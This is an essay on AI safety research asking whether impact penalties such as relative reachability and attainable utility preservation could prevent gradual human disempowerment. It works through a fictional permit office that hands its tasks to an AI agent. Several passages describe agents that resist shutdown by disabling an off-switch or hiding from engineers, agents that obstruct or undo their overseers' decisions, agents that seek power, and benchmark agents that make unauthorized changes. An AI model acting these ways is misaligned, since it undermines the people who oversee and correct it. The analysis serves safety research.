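# Whether low-impact AI agents can prevent gradual disempowerment

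## Gradual disempowerment and low-impact agents

Gradual disempowerment is the slow and possibly irreversible loss of human influence over societal systems, such as the economy, culture and the state, as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation in them. People hand over work and decisions piece by piece, usually because each handover saves them time or money, and no AI seizes power. Low-impact design is an older idea from technical research on AI safety. The designers of an AI agent (a system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal) subtract a penalty from its reward when it changes the world more than its task requires.

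Whether such penalties could prevent gradual disempowerment is an open question. An agent that loses reward for every large change has little reason to take over a ministry or an industry. It is harder to see how penalties would address requested delegation, in which a person asks an AI to take over a task or decision and benefits from the handover. If somebody wants each step, it isn't obvious which one the agent should refuse.

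### How people could lose influence without a takeover

Most work on existential risk from AI, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term potential, has dealt with sudden loss of control, for instance through a system that deceives its makers and then seizes power. *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025), published at the International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a slower route that requires no sudden jump in capability and no AI with hostile aims. The careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in its profile *Gradual disempowerment*, breaks the argument into six claims, which are not equally secure.

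The argument starts from the premise that economies, governments and similar systems serve human interests reasonably well. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that wars and pollution are exceptions, but cites growth in population, wealth and life expectancy as evidence that these systems benefit people on balance.

"Gradual Disempowerment" gives two reasons why societal systems tend to serve human interests. People control them explicitly by voting and choosing what to buy. People also have implicit influence because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. A government that needs clerks, soldiers and taxpayers has a reason to keep them healthy and reasonably willing, whoever won the last election. Clerks also provide a safeguard that nobody had to design, because they can refuse an improper order, carry it out slowly or tell a newspaper.

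AI can remove the need for the clerk. Kulveit and colleagues argue that replacing human labour and cognition weakens both the implicit alignment and the explicit controls. The implicit alignment weakens directly, because it depends on institutions needing people. The explicit controls weaken less directly. People without wages have less to spend and therefore less say as consumers, and voters who no longer staff the state may know less about what it does.

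Much of the argument depends on this step, and a sceptic can challenge it. Retired people supply little labour and still get a lot from governments, largely because they vote, so votes may be enough to keep a government serving people whose labour it doesn't need. The natural reply is that pensioners live in states that depend on other people's work, so their case is weak evidence about a state that depends on nobody's work.

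AI may also win key roles partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly than people do, which could worsen existing faults because institutions pursue their goals through proxies. For example, a media company that measures success by viewing hours already aims for something somewhat different from what its viewers would choose on reflection. An AI that is very good at raising viewing hours would widen that gap while doing exactly what the company asked.

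A loss of human influence in one system then spreads to others. Economic power shapes cultural narratives and political decisions, and cultural change alters how people buy and vote. This can make recovery harder, because people usually correct a failing system through a different one, as when voters make a legislature regulate an industry. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that if the losses reinforce one another for long enough, people could lose their influence and be effectively unable to regain it. They consider that outcome an existential catastrophe.

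80,000 Hours describes a plausible sequence of events that could lead people to go along with this. A financial firm deploys AI trading systems that beat human traders, and politicians use AI advisers to win elections. These early adopters succeed, so their competitors copy them. Later, a corporate board overrules its AI's advice, and the share price falls because the AI had the better strategy. Officials find that they don't understand the systems behind key public services well enough to change them. By then, an organisation may be unable to stop relying on AI without unacceptable losses.

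80,000 Hours itself is very uncertain how likely such scenarios are, and lists the objections that advanced AI might help people deal with these problems and that AI systems that don't scheme might cause some disempowerment without causing a catastrophe. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies their shared and sometimes unstated assumption that AI will progress without interruption. A long stall would give institutions time to adapt, and the steady handovers in these scenarios might never get very far.

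Disempowerment can also be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may be richer and healthier than before. In absolute disempowerment, they can do less than they once could, and at the extreme cannot secure food or housing. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a pathway to absolute disempowerment in which capable AI comes into wide use, displaces people from economically viable jobs and leaves them unable to afford basic needs. 80,000 Hours mentions a society of happy, flourishing people managed by benevolent AI systems, which might look like a utopia. Its inhabitants would have lost a great deal of relative power but perhaps no absolute welfare.

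People who lose their share of influence but keep their comforts can later lose those too, because they depend on whoever, or whatever, now holds that influence to keep providing them. Relative loss is also harder to notice, since living standards may rise while it happens.

### Side effects and the impact penalty

Research on low-impact agents began with simple examples like the one in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), in which a robot must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The broken vase is a side effect, a change that an agent causes but its task does not require.

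A designer can penalize the robot for breaking the vase, but nobody can list every other possible mishap, such as shorting out an electrical socket or damaging the walls. An objective that mentions one aspect of the world implicitly gives all the others no value. Amodei and colleagues therefore suggest penalizing change in general. They argue that side effects are probably bad on average because they disrupt a status quo that may reflect human preferences, such as the preference for an unbroken vase.

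Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, give a general form that covers most of the proposals since:

total reward = task reward − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the state of the world that the agent has reached, and b is the baseline state against which the designer measures the agent's impact. One simple baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far s deviates from b. The number λ ≥ 0 sets how much task reward the agent loses per unit of deviation, so at λ = 0 the agent ignores its impact.

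The penalty has to allow the changes that a task needs. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two examples. An agent crossing a room can avoid breaking a vase by taking a little longer, but an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. A ban on all irreversible changes would rule out the omelette, however much anyone wanted it. With a penalty, the small gain from taking the shortcut is less than the penalty for breaking the vase, while the large gain from making the omelette is more than the penalty for breaking the eggs.

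| Action | Task reward | Deviation d | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 10 | Total at λ = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross the room through the vase | 90 | 1 | 89 | 80 | 40 |
| Cross the room around the vase | 88 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 88 |
| Make the omelette | 100 | 3 | 97 | 70 | −50 |
| Leave the eggs alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 1 the agent breaks the vase, because the shortcut is worth more than the penalty. At λ = 50 it leaves the vase intact but doesn't make the omelette. At any value between 2 and about 33, it makes the omelette and leaves the vase intact. The formula doesn't distinguish breaking the eggs, which is intended, from breaking the vase, which is an accident. It penalizes both as deviations, and the agent breaks only the eggs because the reward for the omelette is large enough to outweigh the penalty.

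In practice, the designer doesn't know in advance which values of λ, the weight on the impact penalty, will make the agent both safe and useful. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of the field, describes the obvious procedure, which is to start with λ so high that the agent does nothing and lower it until the agent completes its task. This works only if there is a wide enough range of λ in which the agent is useful but not harmful, and *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) warns that there may not be. A designer could lower λ a million times with no result and then, on the next step, make the agent dangerous without it ever having been safe and useful.

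Choosing d is hard too. Every action rearranges atoms, so a raw count of physical differences would be useless. *Impact Regularization*, by Turner and Multicore, names two measures as central to current research. Relative reachability measures how much harder it is to reach other states of the world than it would be from the baseline. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes changes in the agent's own ability to achieve a set of other goals.

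Krakovna and colleagues tested measures of both kinds in gridworlds, which are simple simulated rooms divided into squares. In one of them, an agent must push a box aside to reach its goal. On the short route, it pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box somewhere it can be moved back from. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gave the maximum penalty for either push, so the agent had no reason to take the longer route. Relative reachability penalizes the push into the corner more because it makes more states unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that these are toy worlds and present the results as a proof of concept.

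Armstrong and Levinstein were worried about an AI powerful enough to pursue "make paperclips" by taking control of the Earth's resources. They write the agent's utility as U = u − μR, where u is the goal, R is the penalty for impact and μ is the weight on that penalty, like λ. They cap u but not R, so that success at the task can never outweigh the penalty for unlimited impact. If the design worked, the AI would make a few more paperclips and otherwise leave the world alone. Part of the appeal is that designers would not need to specify everything people value. Naiff and Goel observe that people with violently opposed values may still agree on whether an act, such as invading a country, has a large impact.

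### A permit office that hands over its work

In a fictional example, a city permit office has 20 caseworkers who handle 1,000 applications a month. Their work consists of 40 types of task, such as checking that an application is complete, comparing a building plan with the zoning rules, or drafting a refusal letter. Each month the head of the office asks an AI agent to take over one more type, and each handover shortens the wait for applicants. After 40 months, the staff only sign what the agent prepares.

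Nothing goes wrong in this story in the ordinary sense. The agent deceives nobody and takes on only the tasks the head gives it. Each of the head's requests covers a fortieth of the task types and looks reasonable at the time. Anyone objecting in month 17 would have had to argue for making applicants wait longer than necessary.

The office has still changed. At first, the city could not issue a permit without people who knew the rules, and those people could question an odd instruction or notice that a rule was producing absurd results. This is the implicit human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Explicit influence formally remains, since the head can still cancel the arrangement and the staff can still decline to sign. How useful those powers are depends on whether anyone in the office could do the work or spot a mistake, which the example doesn't specify.

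Automating a single permit office is not gradual disempowerment, and a city might reasonably decide to automate permits and spend the staff's time elsewhere. The example isolates one step, a handover that someone willingly requests and that brings a real benefit. In the larger argument, this step recurs across firms, agencies and households.

### Unrequested damage by one agent

The impact penalty addresses a different kind of event from the handover in the permit office. The vase breaks because nobody mentioned it. The head of the office asks for the handover, so it is more like the broken eggs, a change that the task consists of. Amodei and colleagues treat side effects as a stand-in for negative externalities, which are harms to others, and they note that "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it." Applicants like the shorter wait. The gradual loss of human influence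 may harm them too, but in any given month nobody involved sees anything to dislike.

The penalty also applies to one agent at a time. Armstrong and Levinstein designed a case in which this limit is useful. An asteroid approaches, and a low-impact AI may not deflect it because that would be a large impact. So the designers use two AIs, which supply the horizontal and vertical coordinates for aiming a laser. They score each AI only on the possible worlds in which the other is switched off. In those worlds the laser misses anyway, so giving the correct coordinate counts as low impact. Both AIs therefore give correct coordinates, and the laser hits the asteroid and saves the planet, even though each AI has satisfied its own penalty.

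The same gap can arise without anyone planning it. Armstrong and Levinstein list as a known issue that a series of low-impact AIs may have a large impact together even if no single one does. They propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, which they call a patch. This could keep one AI from acting through another, but their separate effects would still add up if the people who commission them don't coordinate.

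Gradual loss of control roughly fits that description. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* classifies it as unintentional and multi-agent, with no single agent that leads to a single defining event. The paper concludes that much of the risk would have to be managed downstream, through how a society integrates AI and meets people's needs. An impact penalty applies upstream, as part of one system's reward. In the permit office, a single agent takes on all 40 types of task, so a penalty could in principle cover the whole sequence, but across a thousand offices with different suppliers, no agent's reward includes a term for the combined impact.

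## Why requested delegation escapes the penalty

With the baseline many designers use, an impact penalty would barely count any of the permit office's 40 handovers. A different baseline would count the loss, but it would also penalize things people want, and it can give the agent a reason to obstruct them.

### Three baselines

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the designer switched the agent on. It works well where only the agent changes the world. Otherwise, the agent also loses reward for changes that people make, which gives it a reason to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues call this interference and built a gridworld to show it. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there just as quickly whether or not it touches the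 sushi. Agents without a penalty mostly left the dish alone. Agents that combined the starting-state baseline with relative reachability or AUP took the sushi off the belt, because eating it can't be undone.

A second baseline, inaction since the start, removes this incentive. The designer compares the actual world with one in which the agent has never acted. The person eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent gets no penalty for the empty dish.

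Penalizing deviations from inaction since the start can cause a different problem, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another of their gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the intact vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. With several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected its points and put the vase back.

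The stepwise inaction baseline is reset at every step. It is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until now and then done nothing for one step. The agent is penalized once for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and gains nothing by putting it back. Every penalty with this baseline performed well on the vase test.

Comparing outcomes only one step ahead misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on a conveyor belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline already includes the breakage. Designers therefore use inaction rollouts, which compare two simulated futures. The agent acts once and then stays idle in the first, and stays idle throughout in the second.

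*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses stepwise inaction because it avoids penalizing one action many times and gives no penalty to an agent that does nothing. But *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) went back to inaction since the start, because stepwise inaction can leave an agent with no reason to prevent the delayed effects of its own actions. In the paper's example, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. With stepwise inaction and rollouts, the agent receives the penalty for the broken vase when it opens the door. Once the door is open, the vase will break by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door behind it.

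Closing the door is also a form of offsetting, and here people want it. Lindner and colleagues conclude that neither baseline is satisfactory, because stepwise inaction removes every incentive to offset, including the useful ones, while inaction since the start keeps the harmful ones.

### What relative reachability counts

For relative reachability, the deviation from the baseline is

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(b, x) − R(s, x), 0)

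Here s is the actual state, b is the baseline state, and S is the set of all possible states. The sum runs over every state x in S, and |S| is the number of states. R(s, x) is the reachability of x from s, a number between 0 and 1. If the agent's best plan for getting from s to x takes N steps, then R(s, x) = γᴺ, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If chance is involved, R(s, x) is the expected value of γᴺ. The maximum sets gains in reachability to zero, so only losses count.

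Suppose that in month 17 the head of the permit office orders the agent to take over the comparison of building plans with the zoning rules. By month 29 the caseworkers are so out of practice that they would need 12 months to resume these checks. Let x be an office in which the caseworkers do the checks, and let γ be 0.9 per month. The reachability of x is 1 from an office where they still do the checks, but 0.9¹², or about 0.28, from the actual office.

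| Baseline in month 29 | Reachability of x from the baseline | Reachability of x from the actual office | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Inaction since the start, caseworkers still do the checks | 1 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| Inaction since the start, another supplier does them | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0 |

The full measure averages such losses over every possible state, so the checks count in proportion to their share of all states, regardless of how much they matter to the city. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving some states more weight and learning the weights from human feedback. With a discount factor of γ = 1, any state that the agent can still reach eventually counts as fully reachable, so a handover that a year of retraining could reverse incurs no penalty under any of the baselines. The formula also measures which states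 the agent can reach, not which states the caseworkers can reach. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same observation about AUP.

### The permit office under each baseline

With the starting state as the baseline, the agent receives the full penalty of 0.72. It is also penalized when the head sends the refusal letters to an outside law firm, or when an experienced caseworker retires and nobody replaces her. The agent can reduce its penalty by making such decisions fail, for instance by being slow to send the law firm its files. This would protect the caseworkers' role but weaken the influence of the people who run the office. Naiff and Goel set this baseline aside because keeping the world that static seems undesirable.

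A baseline of inaction since the start can capture the loss without penalizing the agent for the law firm. This requires predicting how the office would have run for 29 months without the agent, including whom it would have hired and what it would have bought. If the prediction is that the head would have bought a similar system elsewhere, the measured loss drops to zero.

Even a small amount of chance makes that kind of forecast difficult. In the future-tasks paper, Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person who walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The agent should not interfere on those occasions, and it should not break the vase itself on the other nine. It therefore has to know which of the two would have happened, rather than rely on an average over both. Krakovna and colleagues concede that it is unclear how the agent could know this outside a simulation. If the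 forecast were about a city government over two and a half years, nobody could check it even afterwards.

The same penalty also applies to the intended benefits of the handover. Faster permits let people build houses sooner, and once a plot is built on, many states in which it is empty become harder to reach. The agent is penalized for those houses just as it is for the caseworkers' lost practice. Lindner and colleagues show how such a penalty can backfire, using the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The system has a reason to choose a process that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. An agent in the permit office that tried to reduce its total deviation might likewise issue fewer permits and leave the caseworkers as idle as before.

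Offsetting is also possible here. After collecting its reward, the agent could move the office closer to the baseline by returning some checks to the caseworkers, which resembles closing the door, or by slowing the permits until the waits are as long as they used to be, which resembles putting the vase back on the belt. Naiff and Goel add that undoing an old change can hurt people who have since made plans around it, such as a builder who has booked a crew expecting a quick permit.

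Stepwise inaction avoids most of this, but it almost eliminates the penalty for the handover. By the time the agent acts in month 17, the head has already given the order and moved the caseworkers to other work in both the actual office and the comparison office. The offices differ only in whether the agent does that month's checks, so the caseworkers lose the same practice in both.

Inaction rollouts add little to the penalty, even if they correctly predict that the head would soon give an idle agent's checks back to the caseworkers. The agent is idle after the first step in both simulated futures, so the head takes the work back in month 17 in one and in month 18 in the other. The agent is therefore penalised for only one month of lost practice, and the next comparison starts from caseworkers whose skills have already declined slightly.

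Lindner and colleagues argue that the simulated future should follow a policy other than inaction, such as the agent's actual policy. This would help, because the designer would then compare a future in which the agent keeps the checks for good with one in which it never starts and the head returns them to the caseworkers. Nearly all of the loss would appear in month 17, when refusing is still easy. However, designers would again need to forecast what the head would do, and the benefits of faster permits would again count as impact.

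Doing nothing also becomes a worse baseline as the office comes to depend on the agent. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would cause a crash. The agent would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway. In month 40, an idle agent would leave 1,000 applications untouched, and few of its actions could close off more possibilities than that.

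Newer penalties still depend on such a choice. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) subtracts a weighted harm rate from the outcome of each action. It measures that rate relative to a reference action, which the designer fixes in advance or takes from a baseline policy. For the permit office, the harm rate therefore depends on whether the reference is an idle agent or a caseworker with a zoning map.

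### When the change is the task

Even if the designer finds a baseline against which the loss counts as an impact, a requested handover can still escape the penalty because it is part of the task, as breaking eggs is part of making an omelette. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020) count only undesired effects beyond the intended ones as negative side effects. The head intended the caseworkers to stop doing the zoning checks, so that change doesn't count as one.

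A good objection to this is that the head asked for the checks to move, but didn't ask for the caseworkers to lose their ability to read a zoning map. That loss looks like the broken vase, a side effect of the task that the head might well regret. If so, a penalty could be useful, provided that the agent has some way to do the task without causing the loss.

Suppose that taking over all the checks earns the agent 100 points and has a deviation of 10. Leaving one file in ten to the caseworkers, to keep them in practice, earns 90 points and has a deviation of 5. At any λ between 2 and 18, the agent leaves them those files, so the penalty helps keep them in practice. If the head insists on handing over every file, leaving some to the caseworkers no longer completes the task and earns nothing. The agent then takes all the files when λ is below 10 and refuses the job when λ is above 10. There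 is no λ at which the agent does the checks and still leaves the caseworkers enough files to stay in practice, because the head's order rules that out. How much the penalty can help therefore depends on whether the request allows partial delegation, and competent managers who are paying for an AI system will often ask for the full saving.

A proposed fix for offsetting makes this harder. In the future-tasks paper, Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the agent in every state where the task is complete, so that the task reward marks which effects belong to the task. In the permit office, an agent rewarded for as long as it holds the zoning checks has no reason to give them back, just as an agent rewarded for as long as the vase is off the belt has no reason to put it back. Lindner and colleagues object that such continuing rewards give an agent a reason to avoid being shut down, and that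 a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also make the agent ignore harm that follows from completing the task.

Recent tests of language model agents separate the task from its side effects even more strictly. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a set of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task has a list of changes the user has authorized. Any other change the agent makes, apart from routine bookkeeping, counts as collateral damage. In one task, the user asks the agent to forward Alice's email about a plan, but there are two such emails. Forwarding either one without asking which the user meant counts as a violation.

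Of 2,211 runs by eleven models, 15.2% contained collateral damage, as did 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Much of this damage came from ambiguous requests, where agents acted without asking 38.8% of the time despite instructions to ask. On the unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorized change. The worst model overstepped in 25.9% of runs and the best in 5.5%. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) examines a similar problem in coding agents, which can delete unrelated files while finishing a harmless job.

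Both benchmarks measure how agents behave, and neither tests an impact penalty. They do suggest that ordinary side effects remain common enough to be worth preventing. But SABench cannot count an authorized handover as damage, whatever it does to the people who used to do the work. If the head authorizes the agent to approve every plan that meets the zoning rules, an agent that approves them all and changes nothing else has a perfect record. The paper acknowledges this limit, describing its measure as compliance with authorization rather than an assessment of how much harm follows.

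### Raising λ until the agent refuses

A designer who doesn't trust the head's requests could set λ above 10, but the agent would then also refuse other large jobs that take nothing away from anyone, just as it gave up on the omelette.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, note that AUP offers no principled way to choose λ, and they let experience set it. In their method, several overseers, which can be smaller models or simple rules, score each action the agent proposes. The penalty grows with the difference between those scores and the scores for a cautious baseline action. After each step, λ changes by the rule

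λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + η(ℓₜ − α)

The loss ℓₜ is a number between 0 and 1 that records whether something bad happened, α is the rate of loss that the user will tolerate, and η sets how fast λ moves. A bad outcome raises λ and a good one lowers it. Under mild conditions, the agent always takes the baseline action once λ passes a certain value, so Overman and Bayati can prove that the long-run average loss will not exceed α. In tests on software repairs and text-based games, actual violation rates came close to the targets.

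For the permit office, the result depends on what counts as a loss. If only a wrongly issued permit counts, every month without one lowers λ by ηα, and the agent grows less cautious as the caseworkers lose their skills. If each handover counts as a loss of 1 and α is 0.05, the rule allows about one handover every 20 months. Handing over all 40 types of task would then take about 67 years, which would give the city plenty of time to notice and reconsider. But the update rule doesn't define what a loss is, so someone has to decide to count a handover as one even though the head requested it and the applicants like it.

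### Counting what other people can still do

Several researchers have tried to base the penalty on what people might want later. The future-tasks method in Krakovna and colleagues assumes that side effects matter because somebody may later want something else done in the same place, such as putting flowers in a vase that the agent could have broken. The agent receives an extra reward based on how well it could complete a randomly drawn future task, where each task is to reach some state of the world.

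On its own, this reward makes the agent interfere by protecting the sushi for future tasks that need it. The method therefore adds an imaginary reference agent, which follows the baseline policy from the start and then attempts the same future task. The real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents have finished it, so it gains nothing by preserving options that would have vanished anyway. In a deterministic world, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

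In the gridworld tests, the agent without a reference interfered with the sushi in every episode, and the agent with one never did. Both agents avoided the vase and kept the box out of the corner. The exact calculation ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes. An approximation that could handle it left about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an agent without the extra reward.

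The method's baseline is a weakness when delegation is requested, because the agent is not penalized for the loss of skills that the office would have lost by default. Krakovna and colleagues say of bad default outcomes that "the agent does not cause these outcomes, so they don't count as side effects". That is sensible in their sushi example, but in gradual disempowerment the default outcome may be what people need to worry about.

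In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) replace the agent's own future options with the prospects of others. Their agent maximizes α₁ times its own reward plus α₂ times the reward that others can expect afterwards. They call these weights caring coefficients. In one test, two agents each need the same key to enter a factory and build a box. With α₂ near zero, the first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the second scores −123. With a slightly higher α₂, the first agent returns the key, which lowers its own score by one point and raises the second agent's to −33.

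In the permit office, this agent might have the strongest incentive of all to take over the work, because faster permits and a better-run office raise both the applicants' and the head's expected rewards. A variant in the same paper fits the problem better because it caps each person's prospects at their level in the starting state. The agent then loses reward for making someone worse off but earns nothing extra for making someone better off. In an illustration with a shared doll, the ordinary version moved the doll closer to most of the other agents. The capped version left it in place because moving it would have put it out of easy reach of one of them.

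With the cap, shorter waits for applicants could not offset a caseworker's loss. But the loss counts only if it lowers the caseworker's own expected reward, and a caseworker who is glad to be rid of zoning maps has lost nothing by that measure. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also leave open how an agent would learn what other people value, and how to compare different people's rewards when their scales differ.

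*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) measures influence more directly. It shows that an AI that helps a user can reduce a bystander's empowerment, meaning how much the bystander's actions determine what happens next. Its measure of disempowerment is counterfactual, like the baselines above, but it concerns another person in the same environment rather than the condition of vases and boxes. It could detect a handover that suits the head but leaves applicants with nobody to argue with. It would miss the influence the head gives up by requesting the handover, because the head is the user and not a bystander.

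The most promising baseline for this purpose comes from a 2021 blog post by Kosoy, which *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes. In Kosoy's proposal, an agent can pass any decision to a human, and the reference value is the expected performance of an agent that always does so. The proposal is a standard for judging performance, but a designer could adapt it into an impact penalty by comparing the permit office with one in which the agent returns every file to a caseworker. The agent would then be penalized for displacing people, even when the head had ordered it to. This works only if the caseworkers in the comparison are good at the job. They are in month 1, but by month 40 returning every file would produce a backlog and a lot of mistakes, so keeping the agent would look like the cautious choice. A designer could fix the comparison at the skill the caseworkers had when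 the agent arrived, but the agent would then again be penalized for every retirement.

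## Limiting the AI's power or protecting people's power

A designer can try to keep people from losing influence by limiting what an AI becomes able to do, or by measuring what people can do and making the AI protect that. AUP limits the agent's own power, so it gives little protection in the permit office, where people can lose influence without any AI gaining much.

### How AUP works

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, start from a set of auxiliary goals, which are goals other than the agent's task. For each auxiliary goal i, Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could expect for that goal if it took action a in state s and then pursued the goal as well as possible. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

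penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

and the agent's total reward is

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · penalty(s, a) / Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here R is the task reward. The division expresses the penalty as a fraction of what the agent could achieve after doing nothing, so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter.

The auxiliary goals can be random. Spilt paint or a broken machine gets in the way of many goals, so an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary goals will often stay able to pursue the goal its designers should have given it. In gridworld tests, as few as five random goals were enough. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) extended the method to SafeLife, larger worlds derived from Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. With a single random auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks and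 avoided many side effects.

Relative reachability counts only losses, while AUP also counts gains. The 2019 paper explains this with an agent that hides in a factory from engineers who want to switch it off and correct it. By hiding, the agent keeps abilities that it would lose in a shutdown. A measure that counted only losses would not penalize it for hiding.

Turner also has a broader reason for penalizing gains. He conjectures that when an agent's goals conflict with human goals, catastrophe tends to come from the agent gaining power, because power helps with almost any goal. Money and computers are as useful for making paperclips as for curing a disease. An agent that loses reward whenever it gains power has much less reason to take such things from people. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) gives the idea some formal support by proving that optimal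 policies tend to seek power in environments with certain symmetries. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to theorems of this kind and applies them to this one.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without any agent seeking power, so it doesn't depend on how that dispute is resolved. Turner's conjecture also deals with a single capable AI and leaves out the wider effects of many people deploying similar systems.

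### AUP in the permit office

With its usual stepwise inaction baseline, AUP can give a large gain in power only a small penalty, as one of the 2019 gridworlds shows. There, an off-switch ends the episode unless the agent disables it within two steps. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, worth one point per step, and the discount factor is 0.996. Disabling the switch at once is worth 250 points, and doing nothing for one step is worth 249 because the agent can still disable the switch at the next step. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, although the agent would be shut off if it stayed idle. The simplest version of AUP failed this test for that reason. Inaction rollouts restore the full penalty because they compare the agent's action with staying idle until the shutdown.

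In month 17, the head of the permit office orders the agent to do the zoning checks. Suppose the agent could achieve a total of 20 points across all auxiliary goals before the order and can achieve 60 after it, because it can now read every building plan and decide which ones pass. Suppose also that years of good work would bring it enough further authority to achieve 100 points, and that the head would take the checks back if the agent stayed idle.

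| Comparison in month 17 | Attainable when the agent works | Attainable in the baseline | Scaled penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the starting state | 60 | 20 | 2 |
| With one month of idleness | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Years of good work with years of idleness | 100 | 20 | 4 |

If the baseline is the agent doing nothing for a month, the penalty is zero, because the agent has the authority whether or not it does that month's checks.

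Comparing whole futures does count the authority, but it also penalizes the agent for being useful. The agent would gain power because it did its work well and the head came to trust it. It could reduce the penalty by making enough mistakes to lose the job. AUP doesn't distinguish between an agent that lobbies for a bigger role and one that earns it through competence. A designer could exempt any authority that people grant freely, but the penalty would again miss delegation that people request.

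A limit on each agent's power also does little when the work is split among many agents. If the head hires 40 agents from 40 suppliers, one for each type of task, no single agent becomes able to achieve much more than before, but the caseworkers have as little to do as if one agent did everything. An agent can also displace people while having almost no power in AUP's sense. Software that can only mark a building plan as compliant or non-compliant would be useless for most other goals, but it could replace a caseworker who only does zoning checks.

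Naiff and Goel describe a related gap, in which an agent can get around the limit by creating a second agent that it doesn't control. An agent could also do something similar without trying to evade the limit. If it advises the head to buy a specialised system from another company, the authority passes to a system whose abilities don't count towards the agent's penalty.

AUP is better suited to restraining an agent that takes power nobody offered it. With rollouts, an agent that copied the city's passwords to speed up its work would lose reward, because the passwords would help it achieve many other goals.

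In Overman and Bayati, the overseers' scores replace the attainable utilities Qᵢ, so an overseer could rate what the caseworkers can still do. The designer would then need a measure of human power.

### Empowerment and bystanders

One such measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005:

E(s) = max I(A; S′)

Here A is a person's action in state s, and S′ is the state some steps later. The mutual information I(A; S′) is how many bits of information the action gives about the later state. The maximum is over all the ways the person could choose actions. Suppose a caseworker can approve an application, refuse it, ask for more information or refer it to the head, and each choice reliably leads to a different result. She has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment over that application. If the agent's decision stands whatever she enters, she has 0 bits.

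Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing an agent's own empowerment to avoid side effects. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* measures people's empowerment instead. It uses effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states, given how the person actually behaves. Standard empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all the ways the person could behave.

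Measuring people's empowerment can detect a loss that relative reachability misses. After the handover, the permit office still checks plans against the zoning rules every month, so a state in which a plan has been checked remains reachable. But the caseworker's empowerment over the result has fallen because her actions no longer affect it.

The paper considers an assistant that helps one user while a bystander acts in the same environment. Let J be the bystander's effective empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps discounted. The bystander disempowerment that a trained assistant causes is

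D = J(with a reference assistant) − J(with the trained assistant)

If D is above zero, the trained assistant has disempowered the bystander.

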